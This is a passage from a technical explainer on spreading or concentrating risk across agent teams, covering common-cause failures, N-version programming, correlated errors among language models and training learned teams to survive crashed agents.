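| 2%, 2%, 0%, 0% | 3.960% | 0.040% |
| 4%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4.000% | 0 |

An even split is therefore slightly better if any loss ends the mission, and slightly worse if the team can carry on with three drones. The two columns move in opposite directions because all four splits have the same expected number of losses. Spreading the risk makes more of those losses fall on the same flight, which leaves a few more flights with no loss.

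The effective number of bearers predicts the last column well. The chance that two particular drones both crash is the product of their risks. Adding up these products over all pairs gives

$$\Pr(\text{two or more lost})\approx\frac{S^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}}\Big)$$

where $S$ is the total risk. With a total of 4%, this can't exceed about 0.08% however many drones share the risk. The effective number also ranks the two middle rows correctly, while the largest share would rank them the wrong way round.

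The split matters more when the total risk is high, because the formula contains the square of $S$. With a total risk of 40%, an even split among the drones would give a 5.2% chance of losing two or more and a 34.4% chance of losing at least one. With all 40% on one drone, those figures would be 0% and 40%.

### Hoeffding's theorem

Hoeffding (1956) proved in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* that this pattern is general. For a given expected number of events, the actual number varies most when every event is equally likely. If one drone takes all the risk, the number of losses can only be 0 or 1, but if four drones share it, the number can range from 0 to 4.

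Let $X$ be the number of agents lost, $\mu$ its expected value, and $c$ the number the team can lose and still succeed. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the ranges in which the theorem compares an arbitrary split with an even one:

$$\Pr(X\le c)\ge\Pr(X_{\text{even}}\le c)\quad\text{if } c\ge\mu$$

$$\Pr(X\le c)\le\Pr(X_{\text{even}}\le c)\quad\text{if } c\le\mu-1$$

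The drones' expected loss is 0.04, so the upper line applies whenever the team can spare at least one drone, and an even split is then the worst way to divide the risk. When the team can spare none, $c$ is 0 and neither line applies. An even split is then the safest, because the chance that every drone survives is the product of the individual survival probabilities, and a product of probabilities with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

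The lower line describes teams that expect to lose more agents than they can afford. Suppose an operator sends ten cheap scouts into a fire, expects to lose five, and needs seven back. If each scout has a 50% chance of surviving, the mission succeeds 17% of the time. If five scouts are certain to burn and five are certain to return, it never succeeds. A team in this position needs luck, and an even split gives luck the most room. (If $c$ lies between $\mu-1$ and $\mu$ and is not 0, the answer depends on the particular numbers.)

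When a planner evens out the risk between two agents while keeping their combined risk fixed, it becomes more likely that both fail, more likely by the same amount that neither fails, and less likely that exactly one does. Suppose the mission can tolerate $c$ losses. If the rest of the team has already lost $c$ agents, the mission needs both of these agents to survive, so evening out helps. If the rest has lost $c-1$, the mission fails only if both agents fail, so evening out hurts. Otherwise it makes no difference. Evening out is therefore safer only if the rest of the team is more likely to lose exactly $c$ agents than exactly $c-1$.

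Suppose that, in the team of four drones with one to spare, two drones each have a 1% chance of being lost. There is about a 2% chance that exactly one of them is lost and about a 98% chance that neither is, so evening out the risk between the other two drones is about 50 times as likely to make the mission fail as to save it.

Reliability engineers call such a team a k-out-of-n system, which works if at least $k$ of its $n$ components work. A team of four drones that can lose one is a 3-out-of-4 system. A system that needs all its components to work is called a series system, and one that needs only a single working component is called a parallel system.

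Hoeffding compared each split only with a perfectly even one. Gleser (1975) showed that averaging just some of the risks moves the result in the same direction as full equality, if $c$ is far enough from the expected number of losses. For the four drones, this condition holds when the team can spare two or more.

Boland and Proschan (1982), in *The Reliability of k out of n Systems*, show that any step towards evenness lowers reliability if every component's reliability is at least $(k-1)/(n-1)$, and raises it if every component's reliability is below that level. Their proof compares $c$ with $c-1$ losses. For a 3-out-of-4 system the threshold is 2/3, so evening out the risks makes a four-drone team with one spare less reliable as long as no drone's chance of crashing is above one in three.

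They illustrate both sides of the line with the reliabilities below. The right-hand column follows from multiplying out the probabilities.

| Reliabilities of the four components | Chance that at least three work |
|---|---|
| 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% | 90.2% |
| 95%, 95%, 75%, 75% | 90.0% |
| 85%, 85%, 85%, 85% | 89.0% |
| 60%, 50%, 30%, 20% | 16.2% |
| 60%, 40%, 40%, 20% | 16.6% |
| 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 17.9% |

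If a designer can choose any reliabilities with a fixed sum, the best choice can be more extreme than any of these. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972) found in *Assembly of Systems Having Maximum Reliability* that a series system should have equally reliable components. In a k-out-of-n system whose reliabilities add up to at least $k$, the designer should make $k$ components perfect and can divide the rest of the total among the others in any way. The drones' reliabilities add up to 3.96, so if the mission needs three of them, three should take no risk and the fourth should take all of it.

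Most missions can partly succeed, and Hoeffding's paper also covers damage that depends on the number of agents lost. Splitting the risk evenly gives the highest expected damage if each further loss does more harm than the one before, and the lowest if each does less. For the four drones, spreading the risk is safer if losing two is less than twice as bad as losing one, and concentrating it is safer if losing two is more than twice as bad. If damage is proportional to the number lost, the split doesn't affect the expected damage.

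This creates a conflict when the agents carry people, because an even split may seem fairer. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that anyone who prefers to balance individual risks must be willing to gamble on the number of deaths, the opposite of wanting to avoid catastrophes. A follow-up, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of $N$ with an independent risk of $1/N$ for everyone. In a large population, the even risk gives a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. Most respondents cared more about avoiding larger death tolls than about equal risks.

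### When the team needs one agent more than another

Hoeffding's theorem concerns the number of losses, regardless of which agents are lost. But in the survey team, the west drone carries the only radio link to the base, so the analysis must specify which combinations of losses are fatal.

Rausand, in *Structure Analysis*, sets out the standard one. Give each agent a number $x_i$ that is 1 if it works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function $\phi(x)$ is then 1 if the whole system works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the survey succeeds if the base receives pictures from at least three of the four sectors. The west drone then has to survive, together with at least two of the others:

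$$\phi=x_W\,\big(x_Nx_E+x_Nx_S+x_Ex_S-2x_Nx_Ex_S\big)$$

The expression in brackets is 1 if at least two of the north, east and south drones survive. The last term corrects for the case in which all three survive, when the first three terms add up to 3.

A cut set is a group of agents whose failure is enough to make the system fail. It is minimal if no agent can be left out. The survey team's four minimal cut sets are west alone, north with east, north with south, and east with south. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* equates a minimal cut set of size one with a single point of failure, which here is the west drone.

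The total risk is 4% in every row of the next table, but the chance that the mission fails ranges from 0 to 4%.

| Split of the 4% | Chance that the mission fails |
|---|---|
| All on north | 0 |
| Even among north, east and south | 0.05% |
| 2.5% on north, 0.5% on each of the others | 0.53% |
| Even among all four | 1.03% |
| All on west | 4% |

The best and worst splits both put all the risk on one agent (an effective number of 1), so an operator can learn little from how concentrated the risk is without knowing which agent carries it. An even split does fairly badly because it puts a quarter of the risk on the one drone the team can't spare. Which agent carries the risk matters far more than how evenly the other three share it, which changes the result by only 0.05 percentage points.

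Birnbaum importance turns this into a number for each agent. As Rausand, in *Component Importance*, explains, it can be calculated in three equivalent ways. Write $F$ for the chance that the mission fails and $q_i$ for agent $i$'s exposure. Then

$$I_i=\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}=F(i\text{ fails})-F(i\text{ survives})=\Pr(i\text{ is critical})$$

An agent is critical here when, given the states of the others, the system works if that agent works and fails if that agent fails. Whether an agent is critical depends on the rest of the team, not on its own reliability. The definition assumes independent failures, though Rausand notes that analysts sometimes also use the difference in the middle for systems with common-cause failures.

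With a 1% risk on each drone, the west drone is critical whenever at least two of the others survive, so its importance is 0.9997. The north drone is critical only if the west drone survives and exactly one of the east and south drones is lost, so its importance is 0.0196. Moving 0.1 percentage points of risk from west to north therefore lowers the mission's chance of failure by about 0.098 percentage points.

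A planner can keep moving risk from agents of higher importance to agents of lower importance, as long as it recalculates importance as it goes. Once the north drone carries all the risk, its importance is 0, because the other three are certain to return and can complete the mission without it. The east drone's importance rises to 0.04, because the mission would fail if both it and the north drone were lost on the same flight.

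The same rule explains the earlier results for identical agents. Rausand calculates the importance of each component in a pair with unequal reliability. In a series system, the less reliable component is more important, so the planner should take risk off it, which evens out the split. In a parallel system, the more reliable component is more important, so the planner should protect it further and leave the risk on the weaker one, which makes the split more uneven.

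These calculations ignore how much each agent gains from taking risk. To account for this gain, a planner can use the importances as the weights $c_i$ in the damage-weighted budget $\sum_ic_i\Delta_i\le B$.

The chance of failing may also be the wrong measure if the operator values every picture. On average, the team loses 1.74% of the survey under an even split, 1% with all the risk on the north drone, and 4% with all of it on the west drone. Dividing the risk evenly among north, east and south also loses 1%, because losing any one of those drones loses a quarter of the survey. By this measure, concentrating risk has no benefit of its own, and all that matters is keeping risk away from the radio.

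### When the work is fixed instead of the risk

So far, the total risk has been the same for every split. In practice, an operator often has a fixed job to do, and the total risk depends on how the team divides the job.

Suppose the cliff has four sections, and a drone that photographs $\ell$ sections in one flight runs a risk of $0.25\%\times\ell^2$. The risk could grow this quickly because a drone with more to do has to fly faster with less battery in reserve. One drone that photographs all four sections runs a 4% risk. Four drones that take one section each run 0.25% apiece, or 1% in total, so sharing the work cuts the expected losses by three quarters.

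If the risk grows with the square of the load, the expected number of losses is inversely proportional to the effective number of agents sharing the load:

$$\sum_iq_i=\frac{aL^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $L$ is the total load and $a$ is the risk of a single unit (0.25% in the example). Two drones with two sections each have an effective number of 2 and an expected loss of 2%.

This advantage is much larger than the effects of dividing a fixed risk. When all four drones share the cliff, the chance of losing two or more is only 0.004%. Concentrating the work on one drone would remove that chance but make a single loss four times as likely. It would be worthwhile only if losing two drones were about 800 times as bad as losing one.

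Whether it is safer to spread risk or concentrate it depends on how quickly risk grows with load. If risk is proportional to load, the total is the same however the team divides the work, as in the case of fixed risk. If doubling the load less than doubles the risk, it is safer to give the work to fewer agents. Engineers can estimate the relationship from tests. In an example from ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference*, 20 units ran to failure at 7, 10 or 15 volts, and the analyst fitted a power law linking load to lifetime. With such data, a planner can search for the best division. *Optimal load sharing in a binary multicomponent system* looks for the division that maximises the expected lifetime of a system whose components have limited capacities and must meet a constant demand.

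Sharing is less safe when simply entering a place is dangerous. Suppose every drone that flies to the cliff also runs a fixed risk on the way in and out. The table gives the expected losses per 100 flights if the drones that go share the four sections equally.

| Drones sent | No entry risk | 1% entry risk each | 3% entry risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
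| 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |

The operator should send all four drones if there is no entry risk, two if the entry risk is 1%, and one if it is 3%. If $A$ is the risk of one drone doing the whole job and $e$ is the entry risk per drone, the total risk of sending $m$ drones is $me+A/m$. A single drone is best once $e$ exceeds $A/2$, which is 2% here.

Radiation protection involves a similar choice. In an edition of its workplace guidance that predates a 2016 revision, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised employers to keep down both individual doses and the sum of all doses. It warned against holding the highest individual doses to a fraction of the legal limit if that meant exposing more people and significantly raising the sum. An extra worker can raise the sum by receiving a dose on the way in and out. The legal limit still applies to each worker, so the guidance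 supports concentrating exposure only within that limit.

### Over many missions

If the same drone takes the cliff on 25 missions at a 4% risk each time, the team loses it with probability $1-0.96^{25}$, or 64%. If four drones each run a 1% risk per mission instead, each has a 22% chance of being lost over the 25 missions. The chance of losing at least one is 63%, about the same as for the concentrated team, but the chance of losing two or more rises from 0.059% on a single mission to 22% over all 25.

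This comparison favours the concentrated team too much because it assumes that nobody photographs the cliff after the cliff drone crashes. The team then takes no further risk, but it also stops doing the dangerous part of its job. If a surviving drone takes over the role, the team can lose a second drone in the same way, and then a third. In the even team, the survivors may also have to take on a lost drone's share of the risk to get the same work done. The table assumes that these takeovers always work, that nobody replaces lost drones, and that the team flies all 25 missions.

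| Team over 25 missions | At least one lost | Two or more lost |
|---|---|---|
| One drone at 4%, nobody takes over | 64.0% | 0 |
| One drone at 4%, a survivor takes over | 64.0% | 26.4% |
| Four drones at 1%, nobody takes over | 63.4% | 21.6% |
| Four drones at 1%, survivors take over the risk | 63.4% | 26.5% |
| Four drones share the work, survivors take over the work | 22.1% | 3.4% |

In the last row, risk grows with the square of the load, so four drones run 0.25% each and three survivors run 0.44% each.

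With a fixed total risk and full takeover, the split hardly matters over 25 missions (26.4% against 26.5%). A concentrated split is safer on a single flight because the team has a spare drone, but the team will probably use up its spare before the end. Once it has three drones left and needs all three, any further loss ends the mission, so an even split becomes safer. Switching to an even split would help far less than replacing the lost drone, because it only lowers the chance of failing on the next flight from 4% to 3.95%.

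Having the drones take turns at the cliff leads to the same number of losses as assigning one drone to the cliff and having a surviving drone take over if it crashes, because either way one drone takes a 4% risk on every flight. But taking turns also sends the west drone to the cliff on every fourth flight, and on those flights the whole mission depends on a drone with a 4% chance of crashing. Leaving the west drone out of the rotation avoids this.

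### Which split is safer under which conditions

The figures compare the two patterns in the examples above, all with independent failures.

| Condition | Safer pattern | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk, any loss ends the mission | Spread | 3.94% chance of failing, against 4% if concentrated |
| Fixed risk, the team can spare one of several equally critical agents | Concentrate | No chance of failing, against 0.059% if spread |
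| Fixed risk, damage proportional to the number lost | No difference | 0.04 expected losses either way |
| Fixed risk, expected losses at least one more than the team can spare | Spread | 17% chance of success for the ten scouts, against 0 if concentrated |
| Fixed risk, one agent irreplaceable | Concentrate on an agent the team can spare | No chance of failing, against 1.03% if spread and 4% if the irreplaceable agent takes the risk |
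| Fixed work, risk grows with the square of load | Spread | 1 expected loss per 100 flights, against 4 if concentrated |
| Fixed work, 3% risk for each agent that enters | Concentrate | 7 expected losses per 100 flights, against 13 if spread |
| 25 missions, fixed risk, survivors take over | Little difference | 26% chance of losing two or more either way |
| 25 missions, fixed work, risk grows with the square of load, survivors take over | Spread | 3.4% chance of losing two or more, against 26% if concentrated |

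## When do backup agents fail to protect the team?

A backup agent protects a team only if it keeps working when another agent fails and then takes over the job. The comparisons so far have mostly assumed both, but one cause can disable several agents at once, and a working backup may fail to take over. Either problem can matter more than how the team splits its risk. Three agents that each fail on 1% of flights would all fail together once in a million flights if their failures were independent, but about once in a thousand if a tenth of those failures had a shared cause. If one takeover in twenty goes wrong, a pair of agents fails about six times as often as it would with perfect takeover.

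### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure is one event or defect that makes several agents fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures matter because they can undo the benefit of redundancy. The simplest way to estimate their effect is the beta-factor model, which the NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1*, a US guide to nuclear risk assessment, lists alongside two others. The model divides each unit's failure probability $q$ into a shared part $\beta q$, which strikes all the units at once, and a private part $(1-\beta)q$, which strikes each one independently. For $m$ units,

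$$\Pr(\text{all fail})\approx\beta q+\big[(1-\beta)q\big]^m$$

With three units, $q=1\%$ and $\beta=0.1$, this gives a probability of $0.001+0.009^3$, or about one in a thousand, that all the units fail together. Adding more units hardly helps, because the first term doesn't depend on $m$.

The same floor applies to the four survey drones. If a shared defect brings down all four on 0.1% of flights, it uses 0.4 percentage points of the 4% budget. The team can divide the remaining 3.6 points as it likes.

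| Split of the remaining 3.6% | At least one lost | Two or more lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% on each drone | 3.65% | 0.148% |
| 3.6% on one drone | 3.70% | 0.100% |

Concentrating the risk removes the independent double losses, but no split can remove the 0.1% that comes from the defect.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared defects by having separate teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on independently written versions also failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

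Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

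The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

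Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Other faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but caused failures on the same inputs.

### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

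$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice they fail together more often.

The same reasoning applies to agents that face the same conditions. Suppose the drones fly in fog on one flight in ten, and each has a 10% chance of crashing in fog and none in clear air. Each drone then has a 1% chance of crashing on any given flight. But any two drones both crash on 0.1% of flights, ten times the 0.01% expected if their crashes were independent, even though neither drone affects the other.

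Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect a majority vote. In one example with an assumed distribution of difficulty, the vote needed seventeen versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough under the formula that assumes independence. Extra versions can even make a system worse. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on that input than a smaller one.

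Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods, A and B. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain, the chance that both programs fail is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. For example, if one drone crashed only in fog, another crashed only in heavy rain, and fog and heavy rain never occurred together, the drones would never both crash on the same flight. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They also warn that the second method may be so much less reliable than the first that two programs made with the first would do better than one made with each.

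### The dispute over what the experiment implied

Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at UCLA who advocated N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment hadn't tested the method properly because the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the students who wrote them had no common development rules.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's, had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. They denied saying that nobody should use several versions. They concluded only that independence didn't hold for their programs, so predictions based on it may be too optimistic.

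Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001%. In the NASA study, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

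The results support using several versions, but not multiplying their failure rates together to predict the system's reliability. The system itself needs testing, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

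### Agents that share a network, a sensor or a base model

A defect in a shared neural network is more likely to make several agents fail together when their situations are similar. Littlewood and colleagues describe Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular states and the two machines didn't reach identical states. Similarly, the team may lose one survey drone if the shared network misreads an unusual rock, but all four if it misreads fog.

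Training separate networks doesn't necessarily solve this. Fog can still be hard for all of them if they all learned from data without fog, or if all the drones carry the same type of camera.

For agents that run on language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured shared errors directly by comparing the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly warns that hardware from different manufacturers doesn't necessarily differ in design.

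In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit majority voting. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

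Choosing models from different developers may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept a false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

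One comparison used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different model families were less correlated than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type of classifier, that share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 8.4%). Correlation accounts for only about half of these shared errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better safeguard than one from a different family.

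Every model in these studies received the same questions. Robots with different views of a scene might share fewer errors, so the figures are a reason to worry about common causes, but they can't be used as an estimate of $\beta$ for a team of robots.

### Does diverse behavior make learned teams more resilient?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. They disturbed what the agents observed, how they acted or the environment, and measured how well the teams coped and recovered. Teams whose agents shared one network often coped and recovered less well, but sharing helped teams of similar agents, and Li and colleagues recommend it for them. The results don't isolate common-cause failure, because separate networks also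 make it easier for agents to learn different jobs.

Li and colleagues also found that how well a team coped with a disturbance to one agent was a poor predictor of how well it coped with a disturbance to all of them. An operator who tests a team only by disturbing one agent at a time could therefore miss its common-cause failures.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested resilience more directly. They joined a large agent and a small one together and trained them to pass through two gaps in a wall. Some teams used one shared policy, while others could learn a separate policy for each agent. The experiment had four stages:

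1. Both gaps were wide enough for either agent, and both kinds of team learned the task.
2. One gap narrowed so that the large agent no longer fitted. Both kinds of team dropped to about 50% success. With more training, the teams with separate policies learned to send the large agent through the large gap, but the teams with a shared policy never did.
3. The gap widened again, and both kinds of team recovered.
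4. The gap narrowed a second time. The teams with separate policies kept succeeding, and the others dropped back to about 50%.

The teams with separate policies kept a skill through a period when they didn't need it. But they had learned it by practising on the same disruption, and no agent failed in the experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that diversity protects a team against a new common cause of failure or the loss of an agent.

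### When the spare doesn't take over

Diversity can make it harder for one agent to replace another. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) warns that highly specialised agents can't swap roles, so a team without overlapping skills may do badly when one of them fails. Coverage, $c$, is the probability that the team detects a fault and a spare takes over. If an agent and its spare each fail with probability $p$, independently, the pair fails with probability

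$$p\,\big[(1-c)+c\,p\big]$$

The first term in the brackets represents a takeover that goes wrong, and the second represents a takeover that works but brings in a spare that also fails. The table uses $p=1\%$.

| Coverage | One spare | Two spares |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 99% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 95% | 0.060% | 0.051% |
| 70% | 0.307% | 0.302% |

At 95% coverage, adding a second spare barely reduces the risk, while raising coverage to 99% cuts it by two thirds. The bottom row is plausible, since Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment, with software built to commercial standards, in which a second version caught about 70% of the first version's failures.

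Detecting a fault is enough if the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A drone close to a cliff may be unable to stop safely, so another drone has to finish the job.

When two agents make the same error, they fail together, and a team that detects faults by comparing them misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues calculate what fraction of the more accurate model's errors the other model exposes by disagreeing. For models with error rates of 5% and 10%, the fraction is 90% if their errors are independent, but 56% if the errors have a correlation of 0.26.

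Imperfect coverage also weakens the case for concentrating risk. Suppose the survey can continue with any three of its four drones, but only if they successfully cover for the lost one. At 95% coverage, the mission fails 0.20% of the time if one drone carries the whole 4% risk, and 0.25% of the time if each drone carries a 1% risk. With perfect coverage, those figures would be 0% and 0.06%. Concentrating the risk is slightly safer when coverage is above about 50%, and an even split is safer below that. This assumes that coverage is the same for both splits, but it may be lower in a concentrated team if only one drone has practised the dangerous job. Experiments that remove an agent can test whether it is.

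### An even split with a single point of failure

Measures of how evenly a team splits its risk leave out anything that isn't an agent. Suppose four drones each run an independent 1% risk of failure, and the mission needs any three of them. All four follow one planner, which fails on 0.1% of flights, and the mission fails whenever the planner does. The effective number of bearers is 4, the highest possible. The mission fails on 0.159% of flights, and the planner causes 63% of those failures, although it fails a tenth as often as each drone. Its Birnbaum importance is 0.9994, compared with about 0.03 for each drone.

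A radio link that every drone needs would have the same effect. The coordinator in Ono and Williams's market for risk would too, if the drones had to agree on a new split during the flight and had no fallback.

A shared network can also be a single point of failure, even when the agents behave differently. Bettini and colleagues trained teams of five soccer players, and in some teams one player became a goalkeeper. Each player had its own policy components, but all five first processed the scene through a shared network, so a defect in that network could mislead the whole team.

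### What diversity costs

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that $N$ independent versions of a program cost about $N$ times as much as one. It adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. But if related models write all the versions, they may share many faults.

Keeping teams of programmers apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families.

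When agents learn separate policies, they lose some of the benefit of pooling their experience. In the five-player soccer game with kicking, Bettini and colleagues found that teams with no limit on diversity failed to learn the task because the players didn't share basic skills. Teams with a controlled amount of diversity did best.

Diversity can also make a pair of agents more likely to fail, if the loss of coverage adds more failures than the drop in common-cause failures removes. Suppose a pair of agents with one shared network has $\beta=10\%$ and coverage of 99%. Training them separately lowers $\beta$ to 2%, but each agent then specialises, so coverage falls to 90%. If each agent fails 1% of the time, the pair's chance of failure rises from 0.117% to 0.127%.

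## What happens when a learned team loses an agent it relies on?

A learned team can fail completely when it loses one agent, because ordinary training gives the others no reason to learn the missing agent's job. Training the team with agents that crash can fix this, and in one drone task, training with teams of different sizes was enough. It helps if the surviving agents can tell that a teammate has gone. Teams of language models have the same problem, and their performance drops most when the missing or faulty member was the only route for information or approval.

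Removing an agent tests its criticality but not its exposure. Most of these experiments also measured only task success. Only Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents trained under safety constraints, and they disturbed the agents' observations instead of removing any agents.

### Two agents and two buttons

In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained two agents to press two buttons on a 10-by-10 grid within 20 steps. The team lost 1 point for each step and gained 5 for each button pressed. The starting positions never changed, and each agent observed only its own position. With QMIX, a standard algorithm for teams that share a reward, each agent learned to walk to the button closer to it.

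Zhao and colleagues then froze one agent at its starting point. The other pressed its own button and wandered until time ran out. It couldn't see that its partner had stopped, and in training it had never needed to press the second button. A second team had trained with random crashes, and its surviving agent pressed both buttons. When no agent crashed, both teams completed the task, so a test without crashes would not have revealed the difference.

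The surviving agent can cover for a crashed partner without detecting the crash if it always presses its own button and then heads for the other one. This doesn't hurt the team's performance when the partner is working, because the game ends as soon as both buttons are pressed. Ordinary training never rewarded this backup behavior, so the agents didn't learn it.

### How much does practice with crashes help?

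The same researchers ran a harder test in the video game StarCraft II, where a team of units fights a computer-controlled enemy. Each agent had a fixed chance of crashing at the start of a game, after which it acted at random until the end. During training, a program called the coach set this chance, raising it slightly when the team was doing well and lowering it when the team was doing badly. The table gives average win rates, in percent, over five training runs.

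| Team | Ordinary training, 1% crash rate | Ordinary training, 10% crash rate | Coached training, 1% crash rate | Coached training, 10% crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers | 67.0 | 56.9 | 88.6 | 79.2 |
| Three Stalkers and five Zealots | 85.3 | 43.6 | 88.0 | 51.7 |
| Eight Marines | 94.1 | 71.6 | 94.2 | 81.1 |
| Eight Stalkers | 88.6 | 68.6 | 93.9 | 71.3 |

Coached teams won more often in every column, but most of the gain for the team of three Stalkers must come from games in which nobody crashed. With three agents and a 1% crash rate, an agent crashes in only about 3% of games, so winning all of those games could add at most about 3 percentage points to the win rate. The coached team's win rate was 22 points higher. Perhaps the harder training led to better tactics, since Zhao and colleagues observe that an algorithm has little incentive to search further once a simple strategy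 wins. The ordinary teams' results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

A better measure of resilience is how far the win rate falls as the crash rate rises from 1% to 10%. The Marines' win rate fell by 23 points without coaching and 13 with it, while the mixed team's fell by 42 points without coaching and 36 with it. Coaching made little difference for the other two teams. Practice with crashes therefore helped two of the four teams cope with them, but the benefit was clear only for the Marines.

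A simpler method, training with a fixed 10% crash rate, achieved between half and four fifths of the coach's gain when tested at the same rate.

A crashed agent can also disrupt its teammates' work. Zhao and colleagues describe a healthy Marine that stopped acting sensibly after a teammate began to move at random. The coached team avoided this, probably because it had seen such behavior in training.

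### Training against the most damaging failures

Training a team with random crashes uses much of the training time on failures that hardly matter. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the team against an opponent, the Switcher, that learns which agent to disable and when. At each step, the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to malfunction. A second program then controls that agent, choosing its actions either at random or to do the most harm. The Switcher is penalized for each malfunction or limited to a fixed number, so it saves them for the moments when they do the most damage. In a simulated road network, it concentrated them at junctions and at the points where cars enter and leave.

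The Switcher's penalty for causing malfunctions also keeps the team from becoming too cautious. Without it, the Switcher could cause malfunctions all the time, and the team would learn to expect them everywhere. Mguni and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training converges to a stable solution, though the proof doesn't cover deep neural networks.

They compared standard algorithms with and without the Switcher, over three training runs each, in tests where agents malfunctioned. With QMIX, the Switcher raised the final score by 115% for a team of three StarCraft agents but by only 9% for a team of eight. The 115% gain is partly due to a low starting score, which rose from 1.14 to 2.45. But a larger gain for the smaller team makes sense, because losing one agent of three hurts more than losing one of eight. The other gains with QMIX were 11% in the road network, 21% in a pursuit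 game and 45% in a food-gathering game.

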